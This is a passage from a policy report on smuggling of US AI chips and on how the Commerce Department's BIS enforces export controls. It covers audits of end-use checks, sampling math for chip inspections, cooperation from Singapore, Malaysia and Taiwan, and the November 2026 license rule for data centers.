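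Black-market prices are harder to interpret. If the controls made chips scarce, buyers in China should pay much more than buyers elsewhere. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost substantially more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI, however, puts resale prices at up to one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price. In one deal on its list, hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. A premium of that size is substantial, but a well-funded company or a government laboratory could pay it.

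The two sides are partly judging the controls against different goals. If the goal is to keep China's total computing power well below that of the United States, the controls are working, though smuggling makes them much less effective. They are failing if the goal is to keep advanced chips away from Chinese military and intelligence projects, even if only 290,000 H100-equivalents got through, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, because a weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand chips.

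### What would narrow the range

A better measurement of the detection rate would improve the estimate most. Resolving the Megaspeed dispute could change the hand calculation by about 30 percent, but using a detection rate of 10 percent instead of 80 percent changes it eightfold.

Researchers could measure the detection rate by collecting serial numbers from a random sample of smuggled chips in China and checking how many belong to schemes that investigators already know about. If 25 out of 100 did, the detection rate would be between about 17 and 34 percent, and the total number of smuggled chips between roughly 450,000 and 870,000, allowing only for statistical error. The current range is 191,000 to 1.53 million.

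Manufacturers already have most of the serial numbers for the known schemes. Getting a representative sample of serial numbers from chips in China would be much harder. Sellers' photographs, repair requests and informants could supply some, but mostly from chips sold openly. Chips that a company or a military laboratory smuggled for its own use would rarely appear, and existing estimates are also most likely to miss these chips.

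## How does BIS choose what to check, and how well do the checks work?

BIS can visit only a small fraction of the companies that receive controlled goods, so its results depend heavily on which ones it chooses. The most detailed public account of how it chooses is *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, which the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published in May 2026. The audit covers controls on Russia and Belarus, but the office that runs checks under those controls also runs the checks on AI chips.

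### From a shipping record to a rating

To choose what to check, analysts called export compliance specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, guided by BIS's targeting priorities. The specialist proposes a check, and a supervisor approves it. The specialist tries to get documents from the exporter, such as the license, the invoice and photographs of the goods, for use during the visit.

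The specialist then notifies the company, the foreign government or both, and an export control officer arranges a date through the US embassy. If no officer covers the country, BIS can send a "Sentinel team" of two agents from the United States. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that a team usually makes 25 to 30 checks in a week, and that BIS can reach these countries only every two or three years. At five or six checks a day, the team has perhaps an hour and a half for each, including travel.

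Some checks never take place. BIS said in a rule notice, published by the Government Publishing Office, that officers sometimes find nobody at the address and that some governments ignore its requests or delay the visit. Even when a government agrees, it can limit what the officer sees. Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry sometimes gave BIS only half a day for a check.

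BIS responded in October 2022 by setting deadlines for checks, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government still blocks the check after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. BIS generally removes a company from the Unverified List after completing a check and confirming that the company is legitimate, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. An honest company can therefore be listed because its government refuses a check, which gives the company a reason to press the government to cooperate.

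At the site, the officer tries to confirm that the company is real, that it received the goods, and that it still has them or can explain where they went. The officer then recommends one of three ratings:

- Favorable means that the officer found the company using the goods as the rules allow.
- Unfavorable means that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or false information.
- Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company could not be found or would not account for the goods.

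The specialist should enter the result in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating. A favorable rating requires no further action. If the rating is unfavorable or unverified, the specialist should add the company to an internal Watch List, which flags its future license applications for closer review. An unfavorable rating should also produce an investigative lead, and an unverified rating can put the company on the Unverified List.

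After an unfavorable check, agents also visit the American exporter to find out what it knew. If the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, the agents try to "knowledge them up", according to the subcommittee staff's account of a BIS briefing. The visit also makes it legally much harder for the exporter to claim ignorance if it sells to the same customer again.

### What the auditors found in 157 checks

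BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and 676 of them mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Supervisors rated 544 of the 676 favorable, 94 unverified and 38 unfavorable. The auditors reviewed all 132 unverified and unfavorable checks, plus 25 favorable ones that they picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists responsible for selecting the checks. Because 84 percent of the sampled checks were unverified or unfavorable, the sample's error rates do not apply to BIS's checks in general.

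Most of the specialists either did not know about the targeting priorities or did not use them. One looked for suspicious transactions over the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None did a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices. Supervisors said they reviewed the entries for accuracy but did not mention comparing them with the priorities. As a result, BIS often cannot determine why it visited one company and not another.

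The specialists also lacked good tools for a job that a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". They ran filtered searches through millions of lines of shipping data, compared the results from different systems, and typed the details into the case system by hand. Some new specialists did not have clearance for certain databases and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

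Record-keeping was poor as well. For 111 of the 157 checks, the case system lacked the shipping records or other supporting evidence. Specialists produced additional documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked. For seven, they could not find any documents, not even the officer's report of the trip. Missing records would be a particular problem for AI chips, because the next officer to visit a data center needs the serial numbers from the last visit to tell whether the same chips are still there.

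The auditors also found gaps in the follow-up. Specialists had not opened a lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. BIS told the auditors that a company should go on the Watch List within days, but only 26 of the 94 unverified checks led to a timely addition. Another 53 led to additions that took at least 60 days, including one that took 706, and the remaining 15 had not led to an addition. Specialists made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked about them.

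Eight of the 94 checks led BIS to add the company to the Unverified List. Specialists said they should have nominated companies in 19 other cases. In one, a supposed recipient in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS's request. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it. BIS blamed staff turnover for the missed nominations and a heavy workload for the Watch List delays. Understaffing is a better excuse for weak targeting than for these lapses, because adding a name to an internal list takes little time once an officer has made the visit.

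The auditors had also planned to examine how BIS punished violations, but BIS had closed only seven of 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus. Cases generally take four to five years.

### Six recommendations

| The auditors recommended that BIS | BIS's reply |
|---|---|
| Write rules for choosing targets, keeping evidence and listing companies | Agreed |
| Train specialists and supervisors in the new procedures | Agreed |
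| Study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools | Disagreed, because it was already introducing such tools as money allowed |
| Introduce systematic targeting, with red flags and trend reports | Agreed |
| Make sure supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check | Agreed |
| Work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check | Disagreed |

BIS's agreement to four of the six is only mildly encouraging. After a 2020 audit found that specialists used different methods to select checks, BIS agreed to write procedures. The guides it produced explained how to enter data in the case system but not how to find a high-risk shipment.

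The auditors accepted BIS's answer on the cost study and marked that recommendation as implemented, but they did not accept its answer on the number of checks. BIS had argued that any target would be arbitrary and that officers would rush their visits to meet it. Rushing is a real risk, since a ten-minute visit and a full inventory would count equally toward a quota. But the auditors had asked for an assessment of how much checking would be enough, and they pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks.

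The auditors also reported that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS had a stronger objection to this figure, because most American exports, including farm products, fall outside its authority or pose little risk. It would be more useful to know what share of high-risk shipments BIS checks, but BIS has not estimated how many of those there are.

### Do bad ratings show that the checks work?

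In its defense, BIS pointed out that 132 of the Russia and Belarus checks, almost 20 percent, did not end in a favorable rating. Of those, 94 were unverified. Officers found signs of a violation in the other 38, or about 6 percent of all the Russia and Belarus checks.

Those results show that specialists often pick companies worth visiting, but not whether they pick better than chance, because nobody knows how many of the unvisited companies would have failed. BIS could find out by choosing a small share of its checks at random from the eligible shipments. If random checks found violations about as often as targeted ones, the targeting would add little.

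The share of unfavorable checks rose from about 1 percent in fiscal 2022 to 7 percent in fiscal 2023. Specialists may have become better at choosing what to check, or more companies may have been diverting goods. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

### What carries over from Russia to AI chips

BIS uses the same targeting priorities, case system and follow-up rules for all end-use checks, so weaknesses in them can affect chip checks too. Specialists told the auditors that they learned of changes to the controls, including the October 2022 rule on AI chips, by email.

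The percentages apply less well to AI chips, because specialists were coping with sudden, sweeping controls on Russia and many of the goods were small, common components that a buyer could hide or use up. AI servers are large and expensive, and they need a lot of power and cooling. They are much easier to count at a known address, though finding out which company has diverted its servers may be just as hard.

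The subcommittee's findings on where BIS goes are also relevant. By 2023, exports to Armenia from four large American chipmakers were nearly 12 times their 2021 level. Press and research reports had identified Armenia and Georgia as routes to Russia. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion, of which five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. (The subcommittee's total is nearly twice the auditors' 676, probably because it includes checks where Russia was a secondary concern.)

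BIS has officers in several places that matter for AI chips, but smugglers can move to a new country faster than BIS can open a post there. Language is another constraint. The subcommittee cites a House committee's interview with a former BIS official who recalled only one colleague proficient in Mandarin.

### BIS's data tools in 2026

The usual description of BIS's technology comes from a 2022 think tank report, CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, which is based partly on interviews with staff. It describes databases that "crash routinely" and analysts who worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Staff estimated that they spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it.

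Senate subcommittee staff found the same problems when BIS demonstrated its systems to them in August 2024. The core systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a misplaced period could make a search miss a match. To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches and combined their spreadsheets. The case system for checks and investigations could not search the text of the documents it stored and did not accept Excel files.

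BIS has bought much better tools since then. *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts $14.9 million in spending on federal contracts with nine suppliers. About $7.1 million went to Dun & Bradstreet for company records, and $1.7 million went to Sayari, which maps company ownership. BIS began using an analytics platform from Palantir in October 2024 and had committed $4.6 million to that contract by January 2026.

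These tools can recognize when two differently spelled records refer to the same company, and can link that company to its owners and affiliates. An analyst can use them to see, for example, that a new buyer in Malaysia shares a director with a company on the Entity List, which the 2006 systems could easily miss. BIS therefore no longer relies only on web searches and spreadsheets.

However, the auditors found specialists choosing checks by hand. The audit ran from November 2023 to December 2025, so some of the interviews may predate the new platform. But in March 2026, BIS described the automated tools as unfinished and dependent on funding. BIS probably has modern data on companies but an old system for deciding whom to visit and recording what happened.

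BIS told the subcommittee in 2024 that modernizing its technology would cost about $100 million, or $25 million a year for four years. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 would authorize that amount, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026). If the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

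CSIS claimed that fairly modest investments could make analysts five to ten times as productive. Better software may speed up searches that much, but it cannot find a sale that nobody recorded, and it can miss goods that the exporter misdescribed. It would help most against companies whose records contradict each other, such as a realty firm that exports processors.

### Information that BIS does not have

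Private companies hold some of the most useful evidence. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026) gives the example of Huawei, which obtained millions of processor dies from TSMC through the company Sophgo. A firm that takes electronics apart to identify their components discovered this and told TSMC, which told BIS. Banks wants BIS to buy such research directly. This research would help with chips that Chinese companies have had made under a false name, but much less with smuggled Nvidia servers, where BIS needs to find out who sold them.

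US intelligence agencies hold other evidence. Chung (2025), a former intelligence officer, argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that BIS relies too much on occasional emails, briefings and calls to get it. Chung proposes placing about ten analysts from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency alongside BIS's enforcement staff, where they could track smuggling routes and shell companies continuously. Agency heads could assign the analysts to BIS without a new law. The Treasury Department's financial intelligence office could add warnings about suspicious payments, such as the wire transfers in the Hao Global case.

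Companies might object. They report possible violations to BIS partly because they trust it with commercial secrets, and they may be less open if they think intelligence officers will read their reports. Chung suggests keeping those reports separate from intelligence work and having inspectors general check that they stay separate. A shortage of secure offices and classified computers also limits how many analysts BIS could host.

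Better intelligence would help BIS choose which sites to visit more than it would improve the visits themselves, and BIS would still have to act on what it learned, as it has after failed checks in the past. In September 2025, it added 32 organizations to the Entity List, some of them for evading end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily.

### How many chips does an inspector have to look at?

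An inspector at a large data center does not need to find every chip. Suppose the inspector has a list of the serial numbers that should be there, picks some at random, and asks to see those chips. If a share *d* of the listed chips is missing, each pick has a chance of 1 − *d* of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that all *k* picks are present is (1 − *d*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

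1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

If a tenth of the chips are missing, for example, 22 picks give a chance of 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 percent.

| Share of chips missing | Picks for a 90% chance of finding a gap | Picks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The number of picks an inspector needs hardly depends on the size of the site. When a tenth of the chips are missing, 22 picks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. But a small share of a large site can be a lot of hardware. If a data center with 100,000 chips lost 1,000 of them, an inspector who made 22 picks would have only a 20 percent chance of noticing.

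The picks also have to be spread across different servers, because a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. Reading all the serial numbers in one server counts as roughly one pick, so 22 picks should mean 22 servers. An officer could probably check that many in half a day, but 230 servers would take much longer.

This calculation partly addresses BIS's complaint that any target would be arbitrary. BIS would have to decide how large a gap it is willing to miss and how sure it wants to be of finding anything larger. Those two choices determine the number of chips to check at each site.

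### The list, the hardware and the address

The formula works only if the list is complete. If the owner writes the list and leaves out the missing chips, the inspector will find every chip picked from it. The inspector also has to pick chips from the list and then look for them, because picking chips in the server room and checking them against the list would never reveal a missing one.

License applications and export filings are too incomplete to serve as the list. The manufacturer's records would be better, at least for chips whose later sales it can track. Inspectors can still catch gross fraud without a list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a company with a building too small to hold the very large number of chips it bought would probably need to explain the discrepancy.

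Replicas also make missing chips harder to detect. Suppose a tenth of the chips are gone, but convincing replicas have replaced nine out of ten of those. Only 1 percent would then appear to be missing, and the inspector would need to check 230 randomly chosen chips instead of 22. If replicas had replaced all the missing chips, no number of checks would reveal the loss. The thousands of dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that smugglers are willing to use replicas on a large scale.

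An inspector can detect crude replicas by testing whether the machines run and looking for altered labels. A stronger test is to verify a working chip's identity using the cryptographic key built into it. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that companies name in advance everyone who will accompany the inspectors, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

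They also propose a way to sample chips without a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would examine and return them. An owner whose chips are in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden would be small, because data centers already replace failed chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and BIS would ask for 22. But BIS would need a registry of who owns each chip and embassy staff who could spot a fake.

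Finally, inspectors have to go to the right address. In its 2025 audit of Megaspeed, Nvidia could not find more than a third of the chips. Checking six chips picked at random from a complete list would have had a better than 90 percent chance of revealing a gap that large, but could not have shown where the missing chips were.

Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

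### Better counting cannot make up for choosing the wrong site

Suppose that one of 100 data centers has sold a tenth of its chips, and BIS has time to visit ten. If BIS chooses the ten at random and checks 22 randomly chosen chips at each, it has a 10 percent chance of visiting the site that sold chips and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The overall chance of detection is 9 percent. Checking 230 chips at each site would raise it only to 10 percent. If better intelligence made BIS five times as likely to visit the right site, the overall chance would be 45 percent with only 22 chips checked at each.

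Counting chips within a site therefore scales well, because the required sample stays about the same size as the site grows. Choosing which sites to check scales less well, because each new data center adds another candidate and smugglers can make a site involved in smuggling look ordinary on paper. Following resales is harder still, because every sale adds another company whose records BIS has to obtain.

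BIS can reduce the hardest of these tasks, tracing resales, by doing the easiest, regularly counting chips at the largest sites. It then needs to trace only the chips whose serial numbers are missing. Counting would do little about chips that a reseller diverts before they reach any data center, because they would not be on any site's list.

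## Can foreign governments and country-based licenses close the gap?

US law covers an American-designed chip in a Singapore data center, but BIS has no police powers there. It needs the host government's help to visit the site, obtain records from an unwilling company or have a suspect arrested. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires sellers to get BIS's permission before covered chips go to Singapore and four other countries, which gives BIS a chance to act earlier.

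### What BIS cannot do abroad

International law distinguishes between making rules about conduct abroad and enforcing them there. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. The United States can forbid a reseller in Kuala Lumpur from shipping a server to Shenzhen, but its agents cannot search the reseller's warehouse without Malaysia's permission.

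| Task | In the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Get a company's records | BIS subpoena, which a court can enforce | Request to the company, or to its government |
| Enter a building | Consent or a search warrant | Consent, or a search by local authorities |
| Stop a shipment | Detention by BIS or customs officers | Request to local customs |
| Arrest a suspect | Federal agents | Local police, usually followed by extradition proceedings |

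Extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Many transit countries have no offense matching a violation of the US AI chip controls, because the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their lists of dual-use goods, has not adopted those controls. A Singapore trader who sold servers to China without lying to anyone may therefore have broken only American law, though a trader who lied to a supplier about who would use the servers may have committed fraud under both US and Singapore law.

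### Singapore helps, under its own law

On November 17, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He also promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get around such controls.

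Singapore had already allowed an important check when BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025. That February, its police and customs service had begun their own investigation into whether several companies had made false declarations in server purchases. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, received a stern warning and was banned from re-entering Singapore after investigators found that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information. The government is still investigating Megaspeed, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

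Singapore's fraud charges in other server cases follow from the same position, since its prosecutors can punish a lie told to a supplier without enforcing American export law.

They may also have little hardware to inspect. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of its chips are used there, according to 2025 statistics that Tham cites. Wong said that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because suppliers send them straight to their final destinations. The buyer's directors, contracts and bank accounts may be in Singapore while the servers travel from Taiwan to Malaysia. Singapore can help BIS learn who arranged such a sale, but an inspector would need Malaysia's permission to see what arrived.

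Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case involving Super Micro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). This is one government's account, and American prosecutors may have been protecting their own case against Super Micro insiders. Even so, records at the supplier's American headquarters could help Singapore prove what buyers told the supplier, and records in Singapore could help the United States prove where servers went.

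### Malaysia and Taiwan add permits

Malaysia went further than Singapore in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The ministry acted under a provision of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on the country's control list. The provision requires a company that knows or suspects that such goods will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipment.

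If a data-center company near Johor sends its servers to China without a permit, it breaks Malaysian law, so Malaysian officials can act at the point where the American paper trail often ends. But they have to recognize the shipment first. Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 don't match, possibly because many exporters were hiding the destination. Most of that period came before the permit requirement, so the two-year totals don't show whether the requirement has helped.

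Taiwan has focused on particular customers. In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of organizations to which exports of strategic technology need a permit. This matters because so many AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan, and Taiwan has its own security reasons to keep advanced technology from China. But a list of named buyers does little when a server maker in Taiwan sells to a reputable distributor in Singapore and a later owner diverts the servers.

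### The AI Diffusion Rule and the question it left open

The US government once planned to require licenses for AI chip exports to almost every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out this plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January of that year. The rule would have set different terms for different groups of countries. It also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Nvidia called the plan "unprecedented and misguided".

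BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US allies had been protesting it. Singapore and Malaysia then went another 18 months without the license requirement the rule would have imposed. But the decision not to enforce the rule does not explain the diversions alleged in the Hao Global case or the $510 million of shipments in the Super Micro case, which had mostly taken place before the announcement.

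The announcement also left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had changed related parts of the regulations, and BIS was no longer enforcing that rule. A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

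The guidance was more lenient about chips already installed. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that genuine data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. This spared them a sudden shutdown, but it also let chips sold to Chinese-owned data centers during the year of confusion stay in use there.

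### The Affiliates Rule and the pause in Entity List additions

A company on the Entity List can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, in total, by listed companies. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a trading firm and another owned 25 percent, the firm was covered.

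The rule lasted about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, after a trade truce between the United States and China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027.

The gap is narrower for AI chips than for other goods. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a trading firm in Tokyo. If the parent is headquartered in China, the firm still needs a license for advanced chips because of the 2023 requirement on subsidiaries. If the parent is headquartered in Singapore, that requirement does not apply, and the firm can ordinarily buy the chips without a license until the Affiliates Rule returns.

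BIS could add the Tokyo firm to the Entity List, but it paused additions for more than nine months, starting at about the time of the truce. The timing suggests that the administration may have held back to protect the truce. Listing is one of the few penalties BIS can impose on a foreign reseller without another government's help. A reseller that failed a check during the pause could keep buying most American goods under its own name.

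### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule contains two separate license requirements. One depends on where a chip is going, and the other on who will use its computing power.

| | Country license | Data-center license |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Data centers anywhere outside the United States |
| When it applies | A covered chip or server goes to one of the five countries or changes hands inside it | The seller knows that the data center will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
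| Main exception | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the seller files reports | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |

The US-headquarters exception requires monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which could help when smugglers change routes. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores older license requirements for several other groups of countries, so the five countries are additions to a longer list.

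Before November, a data center abroad could generally rent computing power to a Chinese company without a BIS license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. The new rule leaves much of the old interpretation in place. It controls the supply of chips to the data center and also requires a license if the operator later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

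"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. For the newer B200 it is roughly 300 chips.

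A data center with 760 chips is small compared with the largest AI data centers, but it is enough to train a large AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 760 chips, the same training would take about five months. A Chinese developer could do that in one foreign data center without the operator needing a license under this provision.

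It could also rent from several data centers. Ten just below the threshold would offer about 7,600 H100s in total. The rule counts data centers together if they are "linked", meaning networked to share work and copy data as a single system. That makes it hard to spread one large training run across ten sites and stay within the limit. Separate sites could still run a finished model for users, because that work divides easily.

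The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, with a 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they keep serving those customers without one, they face future export restrictions. BIS decides these license applications case by case.

### Would the rule have stopped the known schemes?

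The smuggling cases offer a rough test of the country licenses.

| Alleged scheme | License now needed for the stated destination? | How smugglers might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers for a Southeast Asian company | Yes, if reports that the buyer was in Bangkok are right | Submit false documents with the application |
| Super Micro order through a Japanese company | No, if the papers give Japan as the destination | Change nothing |
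| Janford Realtor, through Malaysia and Thailand | Yes, unless the US exception applies | Claim that an American company will use the chips |
| Hao Global, with relabeled goods | Yes for China, as before | Keep misdescribing the goods |
| Earthmade Computer, through Malaysia | Yes | Misdescribe the goods |
| Thai front companies | Yes | Give BIS the false certificate that they gave the seller |

The clearest gain is in cases like Earthmade's. "No license required" used to be an ordinary entry in an American export filing for a server going to Malaysia. Now an AI server bound for Malaysia without a license should stand out in the database, if the exporter described it honestly.

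The rule also makes some cases easier to prove. Prosecutors used to need evidence that a chip went on to China, or that the seller planned to send it there. Now an American company commits a violation if it knowingly ships covered chips to an unlicensed buyer in Malaysia, wherever the chips go next, and the evidence is likely to be in the United States. Lying on a license application is also a crime, even if investigators never find the chips.

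A license requirement lets BIS ask questions about large orders while the servers are still at the factory. An application for the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case would have let a licensing officer ask for the data center's address and electricity contract. A buyer would find it much harder to fake a working power connection than an end-user statement.

But BIS has to use that chance, and it makes few pre-license checks, so its officers would decide most applications from the paperwork alone. If they approved a false application because it looked complete, the license could even help the smuggler by reassuring every honest company that handled the shipment.

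The exception for American companies needs particular care. Janford and Hao Global were both American companies, at least on paper. A similar shell company could claim to own a data center in Malaysia and order servers for it without a license. The monthly reports would give BIS the company's name, which it would not have had before, but someone would still have to recognize that a Florida realty firm, for example, is an unlikely owner of a Malaysian data center.

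### More applications and more customers to vet

The rule requires applications for sales that previously needed none. If a third of the 423 sales in the invented chain of 1,200 servers took place in the five countries, and none of those qualified for an exception, BIS could receive up to 141 applications for those servers alone. The number would be lower if some applications covered more than one sale.

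Sellers have an incentive to keep supply chains short. If a distributor, a reseller and a data-center company each waited the 2025 average of 62 days for a license, one after another, the server would take about six months to reach its user. A server maker could avoid most of that delay by selling directly to the data center and naming it on a single application. Shorter chains would make tracing easier, but honest resellers would lose business.

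The data-center requirement is much harder for officials to check. When an operator replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, the chips stay in the same racks with the same serial numbers, so an inspector could count every chip without learning who is using them. That evidence is in rental contracts, payment records and usage logs, and BIS needs the cooperation of the operator or the host government to see them. Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centers in Singapore will have to examine their clients' direct and indirect owners to make sure they are not shell companies controlled from China.

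If the rule works, it could also increase smuggling. ChinaTalk estimated the smuggled share of Chinese computing power with and without rented chips, and the two figures imply that Chinese companies were renting roughly one million H100-equivalents abroad. That is about twice the amount it estimated smugglers had brought into China through 2025. If the rule cut that supply by a quarter, Chinese companies would lose about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Some would use Chinese chips instead, but others would probably pay more for smuggled ones.

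### Supporters, host governments and exporters

The rule's supporters see rented chips as an obvious gap in the controls. A ban on shipping a chip to Shenzhen achieves less if a laboratory there can rent the same chip in Johor. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

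Singapore's government has avoided openly opposing the rule. Wong thinks the effect on transshipment is manageable and is more concerned about companies that use chips in Singapore. His ministers want "trusted access" for those companies. On November 17 the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements.

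The exception for American companies will probably cause friction. Garekar describes a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can equip data centers in Singapore without the new country license, while local operators have to apply for one. The exception makes sense for enforcement, since BIS can subpoena Amazon in the United States, but it also gives American companies an advantage over local ones in the countries whose help BIS needs for inspections.

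The rule combines requests for cooperation with threats. Countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and BIS may put companies involved on the Entity List. Resellers had some reason to doubt the Entity List threat, since BIS had added no one to the list for nine months. Pressure on governments may work better, although Singapore had allowed the Megaspeed visit more than a year before the rule introduced these threats.

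The choice of countries is also open to challenge. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion and does not show that new licenses would work better than enforcing the existing controls. The public smuggling cases support including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. None names Indonesia or Brazil as a route, so the argument for including them depends on evidence that BIS has not published.

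Exporters and data-center operators have until January 19, 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster, which advises such companies, expects the TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important issues. It also calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data-center deals with Chinese customers "contestable." Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if BIS now treats those deals as violations.

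Companies with questions about the rule may also not know whom to ask. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." But BIS's licensing officers have to apply the rule, starting with the data centers that need an answer by February.

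## Can companies and independent auditors do the tracing?

The companies that sell and own AI chips have much of what BIS lacks, including sales records, serial numbers and access to the data centers. Several proposals would require these companies, or firms they hire, to do part of the tracing. The proposals differ mainly in who pays for the work and who loses money when a chip disappears.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who is liable if chips are diverted |
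|---|---|---|
| Stronger know-your-customer checks | The seller | The violator, and the seller if it knew or ignored warning signs |
| Accredited export auditors | The importer | The violator, and the auditor if it did not carry out its inspection plan |
| Surety bonds | The buyer, through a premium | The bond issuer up to a set amount, which it can then reclaim from the buyer |
| Whistleblower rewards | The violator, out of its fine | The violator |
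| Sales only to approved operators | The operator | The operator, which could also lose its approval |

Most of these depend partly on the threat of a fine, and that threat is much weaker for some companies than for others.

### When a fine is worth risking

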